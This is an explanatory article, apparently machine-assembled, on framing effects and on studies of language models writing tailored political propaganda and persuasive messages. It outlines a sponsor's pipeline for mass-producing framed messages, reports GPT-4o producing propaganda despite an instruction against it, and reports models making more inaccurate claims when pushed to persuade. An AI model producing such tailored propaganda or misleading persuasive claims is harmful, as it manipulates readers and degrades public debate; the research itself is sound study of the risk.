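# How framed messages written by language models affect readers, and the risk of mass-produced tailored propaganda

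## What a frame is and how its effect is measured

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. A politician arguing for a carbon tax can present the same policy as fair to children, who will live with a warmer climate, or as a source of national strength, because a country that burns less imported oil depends less on foreign suppliers. Campaigners, journalists and governments have long chosen between frames, and psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers have run experiments on framing for more than four decades.

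A person needs time and some feel for the audience to rewrite an argument for readers with different values. Large language models (LLMs), programs trained on large amounts of text that write new text in response to instructions, can produce dozens of versions in minutes. Propaganda is organised communication that aims to move opinion in its sponsor's interest, whether its content is true or false. The worry is that a sponsor could use LLMs to give every group in a population its own version of the same case. Researchers call this tailoring, which means writing a version of a message to fit what the writer knows about a reader or group. They often call it microtargeting when the audience is political.

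The worry about mass-produced tailored propaganda comes true only if language models write frames well, their messages persuade readers, tailored messages persuade them more than a single version written for everybody, and the messages reach people. Testing these conditions requires distinguishing persuasive effects from framing effects. The persuasive effect of a message is the difference in attitude between people who received it and a control group that did not. The framing effect is the difference in readers' judgments caused by changing the frame while keeping the issue and the position argued the same. A message can have a large persuasive effect even if the choice of frame made no difference.

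### The same facts in other words

In the classic framing experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease likely to kill 600 people. Under program A, "200 people will be saved". Under program B, there was a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the same outcomes described as deaths. Under program C, "400 people will die". Under program D, there was a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C.

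Programs A and C are the same, since 200 survivors out of 600 means 400 deaths. The wording alone therefore changed the share of people who preferred the certain outcome by 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

They explain it with prospect theory, their account of how people weigh risky options. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each additional unit of gain or loss matters less to them than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at 600 deaths. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the sure option looks better. The word "die" sets the reference point at no deaths. Losing 400 people then feels more than two-thirds as bad as losing 600, so the gamble looks better. People also tend to underweight moderate and high probabilities,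 which makes the sure gain more attractive and the sure loss less attractive relative to the gamble.

Researchers call this equivalency framing, because the two descriptions are logically equivalent. It is a very clean test because a consistent person should answer both versions the same way, so any difference comes from the wording. But it covers little of what campaigners do. Two speeches for a carbon tax usually give different reasons for it, rather than the same facts in other words.

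### The same position for other reasons

Emphasis framing means presenting different considerations in support of one position. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, describes it as selection and salience, in which a communicator selects some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable in a text. The communicator can use these aspects to define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and recommend a remedy, although a text need not do all four. In Entman's example, American journalists during the cold war treated civil wars abroad as problems, named communist rebels as their source, judged the rebels guilty of atheistic aggression, and recommended US support for the other side.

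What a writer leaves out matters as much as what they include. Entman cites survey research in which most of the public supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Similarly, *Framing Migration News with LLMs* (Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez, 2026) gives the example of a large protest that a reporter can cover as lost business, as a security problem, or as a move by its organisers ahead of an election.

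Entman locates the frame mainly in the text, with the caution that its presence there does not guarantee any influence on the audience. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Framing Theory* (2007), start from the reader instead. For them framing is the process by which people develop a particular conception of an issue or reorient their thinking about it. They describe an attitude as a weighted sum:

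attitude = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is the person's evaluation of the policy on one consideration, and each w is the weight that consideration carries at the moment of judgment. The weights add up to 1. For example, a reader might rate a carbon tax at 80 out of 100 for its effect on children and at 20 for its effect on the household budget. With equal weights, the overall attitude is 50. If a message about children shifts the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the attitude rises to 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56, even though the reader has learned nothing new and has not changed either rating.

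Real messages usually combine a frame with information. The three short texts below, used as a running example, all argue for taxing fuels according to the carbon dioxide they release and returning the revenue to households.

| Frame | Message |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Our children did nothing to warm the planet, but they will live with the damage. A carbon tax makes the people who pollute pay for it. |
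| National strength | A strong country does not wait on foreign oil. A carbon tax pushes us to build our own energy and stand on our own feet. |
| Household cost | Floods and failed harvests already cost families money. A carbon tax is a cheap way to cut that bill, and the revenue goes back to households. |

Only the cost message mentions that households get the money back. If it did best in a test, nobody could tell whether the emphasis on cost or that one fact had persuaded readers. Studies of emphasis frames have this problem because the frames can give readers different facts. For the same reason, readers who change their minds in response to an emphasis frame may be right to do so, since they may have heard a good reason for the first time.

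The terminology is not settled either. In *The end of framing as we know it*, Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) write that framing is "arguably less clear now than at any point in its history", and cite a 2001 article in which Druckman listed seven definitions of the concept. Emphasis framing is the relevant kind for almost all AI-written propaganda.

### How a survey experiment measures the effect

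Suppose a researcher recruits 3,000 people online and randomly assigns them to three groups of 1,000. One group reads the fairness message, another reads the national strength message, and the control group reads something unrelated. Each text is a static message, meaning that people read it once and don't interact with its author. Everyone then rates their support for a carbon tax on a scale from 0 to 100. One unit on this scale is called a point. Many papers call it a "percentage point", which can be confused with shares of people, like those in the disease problem.

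Random assignment allows a causal conclusion because, in groups of this size, it spreads party loyalty, income and prior opinion about evenly between them. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the texts caused the difference.

Suppose the averages come out like this:

| Group | Average support | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 50 | – |
| Fairness | 56 | 6 |
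| National strength | 56 | 6 |

Each message has a persuasive effect of 6 points, but the framing effect is 56 − 56 = 0, so it made no difference which one people read. The two texts may share whatever moved the readers, or two different appeals may have happened to work equally well. We can't tell which from the averages. A researcher who tested only the fairness message against the control group might well have attributed all 6 points to the fairness frame, while one who compared the two messages without a control group would have found no difference and might have concluded that neither had any effect.

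An average can also hide a framing effect. Suppose half the readers are liberals and half are conservatives, in the American sense. The fairness message moves liberals by 8 points and conservatives by 4, while the national strength message moves liberals by 4 and conservatives by 8. Both messages average 6 points, so the overall framing effect is still zero. But a campaign that sent each group the message that moves it more would gain an average of 8 points, 2 more than if it sent everyone the same message. Those 2 extra points are what a propagandist gains by tailoring.

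Researchers who use different scales cannot compare points directly, so they often divide an effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation of support is 25 points, an effect of 6 points is 0.24 standard deviations. Researchers commonly call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

The spread also determines how many people an experiment needs. With 1,000 readers in each group and a standard deviation of 25, a measured difference of 6 points has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. With 100 in each group, the margin is about 7 points, so the same difference could be due to chance. Framing effects are even harder to measure when they run in opposite directions in different groups of readers, because the researcher has to split the sample into smaller groups.

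### Moral foundations and moral reframing

The most directly tested way of matching frames to readers in this line of research draws on moral foundations theory, which holds that human morality rests on a few basic concerns. The standard list has five: care for others and their protection from harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, whose violation often provokes disgust. In surveys, American liberals endorse care and fairness more strongly than conservatives do, while conservatives put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity than liberals do.

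Moral reframing uses this difference by arguing for a position in terms of moral values held by people who usually oppose it. Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, first examined how advocates talk about the environment in 232 newspaper opinion pieces and 51 online videos, and found that care was the most prominent of the five concerns. They then randomly assigned 308 people to three groups. One group read an appeal about the harm people do to the environment and the need to protect it. Another read about pollution and contamination and the need to clean and purify the environment. The control group read a history of neckties.

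Conservatives who read the purity appeal expressed more pro-environmental attitudes than conservatives who read the care appeal, by 0.60 units on the study's scale. They also scored 0.39 units above conservatives in the necktie group. Liberals' attitudes did not differ reliably between the groups. Among participants who read the purity appeal, the usual gap between liberals and conservatives in environmental attitudes was not statistically detectable.

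For conservatives, the framing effect was 0.60, but the persuasive effect of the purity appeal, measured against the necktie group, was only 0.39. The remaining 0.21, about a third of the framing effect, arises because conservatives who read the ordinary care appeal scored lower than those who read about neckties, a difference that Feinberg and Willer do not count as a real effect.

Two features of the design call for more caution. The appeals came with different photographs, so they differed in more than wording. The sample also leaned liberal, so the "conservative" in these estimates, defined as someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant, scores only about 4.4 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). Such a person is barely right of centre and quite different from the committed opponent a propagandist would most like to convert.

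*From Gulf to Bridge* (Feinberg and Willer, 2015) extended the idea to other issues and also tested it on liberals. Liberals who read that the military helps poor and disadvantaged people achieve equal standing supported high military spending more than liberals who read that it unifies the nation and keeps it great, by 0.52 on a five-point scale. That experiment had no control group, so the difference may have arisen because the patriotic text put liberals off. A further experiment, on same-sex marriage, added a control group that read a history of skiing. Conservatives who read about same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans supported same-sex marriage more than conservatives who read an equal-rights argument, by 0.58, and more than those who read about skiing, by 0.52. Nearly all of this framing effect therefore came from the patriotic text persuading conservatives, rather than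 the equal-rights argument putting them off, although the margin of error on the skiing comparison ranged from almost nothing to about one unit.

Later attempts to replicate the environmental result have failed. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?* was a preregistered replication, whose researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance. They compared separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity with an ordinary environmental message, and none narrowed the political divide. FORRT's replication database lists one replication of *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an earlier experiment on moral framing and climate attitudes, and records it as failed. In both studies in that replication, by Voit and colleagues (2026), appeals to conservative values did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives.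 These failures all concern the environment, where the original claim was most prominent, and they make it unsafe to assume that a text in the right moral vocabulary will persuade the other side.

In the 2015 paper, Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would convince conservatives, with a chance at a $50 bonus for those who succeeded. Only 9% appealed to conservative values, and 34% wrote something that contradicted them. Conservatives did no better when asked to persuade liberals to make English the official language, with 8% appealing to liberal values. But in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla offered 249 American liberals a choice between two ready-made environmental messages for a conservative audience, and 73% picked the one built on conservative values. Those who refused it mostly wanted to stay true to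 their own beliefs. The tasks and topics differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many people will use a reframed argument if somebody else writes it, and a language model can do that writing.

### How large framing effects were before AI

Results vary a great deal between single experiments, so a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many, gives a more stable estimate. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing, all done before chatbots such as ChatGPT. On average, framing had medium-sized effects on political attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. Its effects were small in the more realistic studies where people saw competing frames.

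By the usual convention, a medium effect on the carbon tax scale above would be around 12 points. That is a large difference, and any particular pair of messages may not produce it. The pooled studies cover several types of framing, and participants in an experiment are shown the text, whereas a propagandist can't count on people seeing it. The result for behaviour matters more to concerns about propaganda, because a sponsor usually wants votes, donations or protesters, and a change in survey answers is worth little without them.

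People wrote the messages in these experiments, usually in only a few versions each. The experiments therefore could not show how a frame affects readers when a language model writes it, or what changes when a sponsor can produce such frames in bulk.

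## How a language model writes one message in many frames

To produce the three carbon tax messages, a sponsor gives a language model the position to argue and a description of the audience or the values to appeal to, and the model writes a draft. A second program, which may be another language model, then checks that the draft uses the intended frame and still argues the same position. The sponsor discards drafts that fail and repeats the process for the next audience, changing only the description.

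Each step can fail. The description of the audience may be wrong, the draft may drift from the position, and the check may count words that have little to do with the frame.

### From assembled sentences to instructions

Early systems assembled framed arguments from existing text. *The Moral Debater* (Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues, 2022) extended Project Debater, an IBM system that builds arguments this way. A user entered a topic, a side and a set of moral foundations. The system searched 400 million news articles for sentences on the topic, and a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) tagged each sentence with the foundations it appealed to. The system dropped any sentence that had no moral content or that appealed to a foundation the user had not requested. It kept the sentences that were likely to contain a claim or evidence for the chosen side, grouped them by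 theme and joined them into paragraphs. An argument against globalisation focused on weakened nation-states and lost traditions when the user chose loyalty, authority and purity, and on gender inequality and harm to indigenous peoples when the user chose care and fairness.

Alshomary and colleagues made 60 arguments this way. For each side of ten topics, they produced a text built on care and fairness, a text built on loyalty, authority and purity, and a text with no moral filter. Two of the researchers then marked the moral passages in all the texts. Care and fairness accounted for 53% of the moral content in the texts built on them, compared with 32% in the unfiltered texts. But loyalty, authority and purity together accounted for 66% in the texts built on them and 68% in the unfiltered ones, so filtering for these three did not raise their share. The classifier was probably part of the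 reason, since it averaged only 0.40 on an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1.

Three liberals and three conservatives ranked the texts by effectiveness, and the conservatives preferred the care and fairness versions. This is very weak evidence against moral reframing, because only six people took part and the texts meant for conservatives were no more conservative in their moral content than the unfiltered ones. Alshomary and colleagues call the results preliminary.

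An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word given all the text so far, including the instructions. If the instructions mention a conservative, words common in conservative writing become more likely.

Simmons (2022), in *Moral Mimicry*, measured how far a political label alone shifts a model's moral vocabulary. The models came from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and OPT families, all now long out of date. Simmons took 3,000 short scenarios and had each model explain, as a liberal and as a conservative, why the behaviour was moral and why it was immoral. Each answer ran to about 50 words. Simmons then counted moral words with three published dictionaries, which list words associated with each foundation, and calculated:

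share of a foundation = words linked to that foundation ÷ words linked to any foundation

The effect of the label on a moral concern, such as care, is the share of moral words about that concern under "liberal" minus the share under "conservative", for the same scenario and verdict. If 6 of 10 moral words concern care under the liberal label and 4 of 10 do under the conservative one, the effect on care is 20 percentage points.

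Five foundations, four models and three dictionaries gave 60 such effects. In 49, the label shifted the vocabulary as moral foundations theory predicts, towards care and fairness for liberals and towards the other three foundations for conservatives. The other 11 went in the opposite direction, but each was smaller than one percentage point. Simmons calls this ability to adapt vocabulary to the label moral mimicry. It tended to be stronger in larger models, although the relationship is uncertain with so few models. The GPT-3.5 models showed it most strongly despite being no larger than the biggest GPT-3 model, which suggests that their additional training mattered too.

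Instructions of this kind can change what a model does as well as the words it uses. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) describes models prompted to prioritise one moral foundation and then asked to make a donation. Models told to prioritise avoiding harm gave 39% less than models told to prioritise loyalty.

This sensitivity is also a problem for a sponsor, because describing the reader to the model may change the position a message argues as well as its frame. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested models with politically contested terms for the same thing ("estate tax" and "death tax" are a familiar American pair). Swapping the terms alone reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of matched comparisons for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4.2% for closed ones. Of the biographical details about a user, stated political ideology moved the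 models' positions most. The tests did not assign the model a side, so positions probably shift less when the instructions name the one to argue. Sponsors still have good reason to check the position of every draft as well as its frame.

### Checking for the frame

A dictionary check takes the least effort but is crude. The fairness message in the running example contains none of the words "fair", "just" or "equal", but it does contain "damage", which a dictionary might well count as a word about care. A program could therefore assign a clear fairness argument to the wrong foundation.

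Dictionary counts are more useful for comparing large numbers of texts. Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*, had three models attack 972 press releases from ten American government agencies. For each release, each model wrote an attack using each of 23 persuasive techniques, once as a press statement and once as a social media post, which makes 134,136 texts. Kao and colleagues withheld their exact prompt to avoid helping imitators. On average, the moral words in the attacks divided as follows:

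| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32% | 12% | 26% | 26% | 4% |
| Gemma 2 | 42% | 8% | 20% | 27% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 31% | 9% | 32% | 24% | 3% |

The technique changed the mixture of moral words. When GPT-4 appealed to authority, for example, the share of authority words rose to 42%. The subject matter may explain much of the pattern in the averages, which Kao and colleagues read as each model's moral signature. Most of the agencies work on defence, and an attack on a defence press release will mention protection and security whoever writes it. The models' habits are hard to separate from the topic without attacks by human writers on the same releases.

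Unlike word lists, trained classifiers can use the context within a sentence. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026), in *When Agents Persuade*, trained one classifier to identify propaganda articles and others to find particular rhetorical techniques sentence by sentence. They then gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small 3 the central claims of 1,000 news articles and asked for a propaganda-style article on each. The article classifier labelled 99% of GPT-4o's articles, 77% of Llama's and 99% of Mistral's as propaganda. When they asked the same models for ordinary articles, it labelled 0%, 14% and 25% as propaganda, respectively.

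All three models produced more emotionally loaded language, exaggeration and flag-waving (appeals to national or group pride) than human propagandists did. GPT-4o's articles contained about three times as much flag-waving and four times as many appeals to fear as the human-written ones. The exception was name-calling, which GPT-4o used about as much as people did and Llama and Mistral used less.

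The classifier for whole articles agreed closely with three human annotators on a sample of Llama's output. The technique classifiers were less reliable. They flagged insults that a reporter was quoting and treated phrases such as "our state" as flag-waving in a message of sympathy after an earthquake. Jose and colleagues dropped a sixth technique, casting doubt, because its classifier agreed poorly with the annotators. The classifiers also detect a style, but propaganda in the sense used here depends on who organises a message and why. The three carbon tax messages are calm and short, so a classifier trained on lurid news articles might flag none of them, even if a hidden sponsor had sent each to a different audience.

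Some models, including GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the request. GPT-4o complied, and a standing instruction against producing propaganda made no difference, as 99% of its articles were still classed as propaganda. Jose and colleagues therefore retrained a model, Llama 3.1, in three ways, using pairs of articles on the same claim, one propagandistic and one not. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model only on the acceptable articles. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both and makes the acceptable article more probable relative to the other. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines the two methods in a single round of training. The researchers then asked each version for propaganda on 250 new claims.

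| Version of Llama 3.1 | Articles classed as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

Two annotators read 50 of the ORPO articles. One judged 49 of them free of propaganda and the other judged all 50 free of it, so the improvement was not just an error by the classifier. ORPO would help a company that offers a model through its own service and controls which version people use. It does little against a sponsor who downloads an open-weight model, because that sponsor can keep the original version.

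### Personas on an ordinary computer

Downloaded models only matter if they write well enough. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) found that fairly small ones can stay in character. Olejnik defined eight personas (identities that a model is told to write as), from far left to far right, each with a tone and a style of communication, and tested four models that can run on consumer hardware, including one built into Chrome. The models replied in character to 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. In half the runs they answered the original post, and in the other half the comment that had changed the poster's mind. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal.

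Another run of a small model, with no human raters, scored how well each reply matched its persona's style, tone and political stance. The median scores were between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5. The scoring model was also one of the four that wrote the replies, but it gave its own replies the lowest average scores, so it does not seem to have favoured them.

Olejnik's main conclusion is that the persona matters more than the model. On a separate score for ideological adherence, with a maximum of 4.6, the four models' averages in replies to counter-arguments ranged only from 3.9 to 4.1. The personas' averages ranged from about 3.5 for a formal, condescending moderate to just over 4.5 for an aggressive, sarcastic far-right voice. Part of that gap comes from the score itself, which gives 30% of its weight to forceful expression and so marks down personas that are meant to be moderate. The four models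 were also broadly similar in ability, and the results could be different with much weaker or stronger ones. Still, it seems safe to conclude that a sponsor could swap one of these four models for another and lose little.

Replying to an opponent made the writing more extreme. Depending on the model, the judge marked 42% to 64% of the far-left and far-right personas' replies to the original post as both forceful and openly ideological, compared with 69% to 85% of their replies to a counter-argument. Olejnik suggests that such steady personas could help identify automated accounts, since a person's tone and views may vary more. The experiment did not include the human posters needed to test this.

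Kao, Jose and Olejnik all rated texts, and none measured whether readers changed their opinions. A high score for a persona does not even show that readers would recognise it, and they often don't. These studies do show that framed text is cheap and plentiful, including for sponsors of real campaigns who would rather not depend on a company that can cut off their access.

### When the model changes the values

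A model asked to improve someone's argument may replace the values it rests on. *LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2026) reports a study with 465 people in India and the United States. Some wrote comments in online discussions of same-sex marriage or Islam, and GPT-4 rewrote them to be "constructive", meaning roughly respectful, factual and balanced. GPT-4's instructions included the writer's country and stance. The researchers then labelled the values in 336 pairs of comments, using a standard psychological list of ten basic values instead of the moral foundations.

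| Value | Share in human comments | Share in GPT-4 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism (equality and social justice) | 29.6% | 42.7% |
| Benevolence (the welfare of others) | 12.1% | 21.2% |
| Security (social order and stability) | 18.2% | 10.6% |
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Conformity (following rules) | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The change was much larger for opponents of same-sex marriage. Tradition fell from 29.9% of the values in their comments to 9.4%, and universalism rose from 16.9% to 44.5%. When the values changed in comments by opponents of same-sex marriage or Islam, the stance became more neutral or supportive in 91% of cases. One Indian participant wrote that gay marriage would harm the country's heritage and culture, and GPT-4 returned a comment explaining why it would not harm them.

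Shahid and colleagues also showed pairs of comments, a human version and its rewrite, to new participants who shared the writer's stance and country, without revealing who wrote which. Participants chose the rewrite as closer to their own values about 60% of the time. But Americans who opposed same-sex marriage chose the human version 57% of the time, while Americans who supported it chose the rewrite 68% of the time.

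This result seems to contradict Simmons and Olejnik, whose models readily produced conservative language. The instructions probably explain the difference. Simmons and Olejnik told their models which political identity to write from, whereas this study asked for a respectful and balanced comment, which pushes the model towards tolerance. The study shows that a sponsor who asks GPT-4 for a more reasonable version of a traditionalist argument may get a different argument, even when the instructions mention the writer's stance. It does not show that GPT-4 cannot write a traditionalist argument.

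Describing the audience is harder still when the sponsor knows little about it and asks the model to do it. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, tested how accurate such descriptions are. It compared survey answers on moral values from 90,802 people in 48 countries with several GPT models' estimates of how the average person in each country would answer. Llama and Gemini models were given similar tests. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States and Australia and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They underestimated concern for purity and equality almost everywhere, and their estimates were least accurate in the Middle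 East and sub-Saharan Africa.

Prompting the models in the local language did not remove the bias. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, prompted the models in languages such as Arabic and Urdu, and found similar results. The main survey recruited people online, who may be better educated and more connected to the wider world than their compatriots. If they also hold more Western values, the models' true errors could be larger than the measured ones.

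An automatic check would not catch this mistake, because it tests whether the text contains the requested frame, not whether the audience cares about it. A sponsor with its own surveys or local staff can correct the description of the audience before the model writes the messages. A sponsor that relies on the model's description of Moroccans could send thousands of fluent messages that leave out purity, which Moroccans may value more than the model estimates.

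## How far an AI-written message moves a reader, and why

### The first tests, with GPT-3

The first large experiments on readers used GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) started from six articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two stating the main point, along with three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, and had it write new articles arguing the same thesis. On average, 24.4% of Americans who read nothing on a topic agreed with the thesis, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda. GPT-3 could match the original when a person improved the instructions or discarded weak drafts.

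*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports effects that look much smaller. Its three experiments, with 4,829 people in total, covered policies including a carbon tax, an assault weapons ban and paid parental leave. Messages by GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5 mostly raised support by 2 to 4 points compared with a neutral text, and messages by ordinary people did about as well. Readers who found the AI messages persuasive tended to see their author as factual, logical and dispassionate, while those persuaded by the human messages tended to see the author as original.

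A rise of 19 percentage points in agreement can't be compared directly with a rise of 3 points in support. Goldstein and colleagues counted how many people agreed or strongly agreed on a five-point scale, while Bai and colleagues averaged everyone's position on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose that positions above 50 on the longer scale count as agreement, and that 20 of 100 readers are at 48 while the rest are well away from the middle. A message that moves everyone up by 4 points raises the average by 4 points, but it raises the share who agree by 20 percentage points. A message that moves hostile readers from 10 to 40 raises their average by 30 points without adding anyone to the share who agree.

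The topics differed too. One of the propaganda theses was that Western sanctions had caused a shortage of medical supplies in Syria. Few Americans would have had a firm view on that, so an article asserting it gives them a new claim to consider, while most people have heard arguments about gun control for years. Converting both effects to standard deviations would not remove this difference, so the two studies cannot show whether GPT-3 is a strong or a weak persuader in general.

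### Larger models and human writers

Hackenburg, Tappin, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 static messages on ten American political issues and tested them on 25,982 people. The largest models persuaded only slightly better than models a tenth of their size. Most of that advantage came from writing coherently and staying on the subject, and after the researchers adjusted for this, size had no detectable effect. A sponsor who wants short persuasive texts therefore gains little from using the most powerful model, provided a smaller one can write coherently and stay on the subject.

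Early comparisons found language models about as persuasive as human writers. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies, including Goldstein's and Bai's, with 17,422 participants in total. On average the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.05 in favour of people to 0.09 in favour of the models. If the standard deviation is 25 points, as in the carbon tax example, 0.02 standard deviations is half a point.

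The studies behind that average differ by much more than chance would produce. Hölbling and colleagues looked for reasons and found that models seemed to do better, relative to people, in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated the effects of several features at once from only 12 results, and they warn that the pattern may not hold up. Their search also ended in May 2025, and the models in the pooled studies ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

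A more recent estimate is higher but less reliable. In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) tested a system of AI agents on the same question. The system, which finds and pools studies without human help, estimated the models' advantage at 0.14 standard deviations, based on eight studies. One of the eight measured whether people preferred AI-written messages, rather than whether the messages persuaded them, and Taherinezhad and colleagues count its inclusion as an error. They regard the two estimates as similar because the difference is less than 0.20, but researchers usually call an effect of 0.20 small, so that tolerance is too wide to distinguish a small advantage from none, which is the point in dispute.

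### Static messages and conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is by far the largest test of newer models. It reports three experiments with 76,977 British participants, some of whom took part more than once. Nineteen models argued an assigned side of one of 707 political issues, usually in a text conversation of about nine minutes and seven exchanges. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and afterwards, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

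Some participants read a static 200-word message instead of having a conversation with the model. GPT-4o's messages moved them by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. These two figures are the most relevant to mass-produced propaganda, which people mostly read without answering. Conversations with the same models moved people 2.9 and 3.6 points more, respectively. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.9 is about 48% of 6.1.

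A month later, conversations had lost almost all of their advantage over static messages. GPT-4o's conversations had gained 8.8 points at first, of which 3.2 (36%) remained. In a second round of conversations on a wider range of issues, 42% of the gain remained. The static messages had gained 6.1 points at first and kept 3.0. That last figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so conversations may still have had a modest lead. Still, on this evidence, a sponsor who wants to affect opinion a month later has little reason to replace leaflets with chatbots.

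Larger models were more persuasive in conversation, though not in single messages. A model trained with ten times as much computing power moved people about 1.6 points more. The changes developers made to a model after its initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen or more candidate replies would be most persuasive, and sent only that reply. This raised a small version of Llama 3.1, which can run on a laptop, from 5.9 points to 9.0, about the level of the older GPT-4o.

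A sponsor therefore does not need a leading company's best model to be persuasive. But the filter was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 conversations with measured changes in opinion. Few propagandists have data like that, although one who obtained such a filter could reuse it.

### Eight ways of arguing

The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions in each conversation. The table below shows how far each strategy moved people compared with the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, averaged over all the experiments. The last column gives the average number of factual claims per conversation in the third experiment, which used only advanced models.

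| Strategy | What the model was to do | Effect compared with plain instruction (points) | Factual claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Supply facts and evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Free choice | Use any of the other strategies, or none | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Argue in the manner of British parliamentary debates | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible | – | 4.3 |
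| Storytelling | Tell personal stories | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's core moral values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.5 | 2.4 |

Moral reframing ranked seventh of eight in persuasiveness. It was 0.8 points less persuasive than a plain instruction with no strategy, a difference too large to put down to chance, and about 3 points less persuasive than supplying information. All the strategies still persuaded people. The plain instruction moved them by 8.3 points compared with the control group, so moral reframing must have moved them by 7 to 8 points.

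Moral reframing, the technique that Feinberg and Willer made famous, did poorly here. But the result applies to moral reframing as these models carried it out, in live conversation, with people whose moral values they often had to guess. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people may respond less well to stories and sympathetic questions when they come from a machine.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

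Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the ranking to information density, which they define as the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts closely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but with so few strategies, the plausible range was 0.09 to 0.99.

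Making more claims did not always make the models more persuasive. Models with the norms instruction made nearly three times as many claims as models with the plain one, but overall they persuaded no better. In the third experiment, which supplied the counts in the table, they did worse by 0.9 points. Models told to use storytelling also made more claims than those with the plain instruction and were no more persuasive. The kind of claim seems to matter as well as the number. Telling someone that most people support a policy is a factual claim, but it gives them no reason to think the policy works.

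Persuasion by information had a cost in accuracy. A version of GPT-4o with web access checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. The share fell when models had to supply as much information as possible:

| Model (third experiment) | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, information instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 72% |
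| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
| Grok-3 | 73% | 45% |

The researchers also estimated what would happen if a sponsor combined the most persuasive model, instruction and training. Such conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. The models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation.

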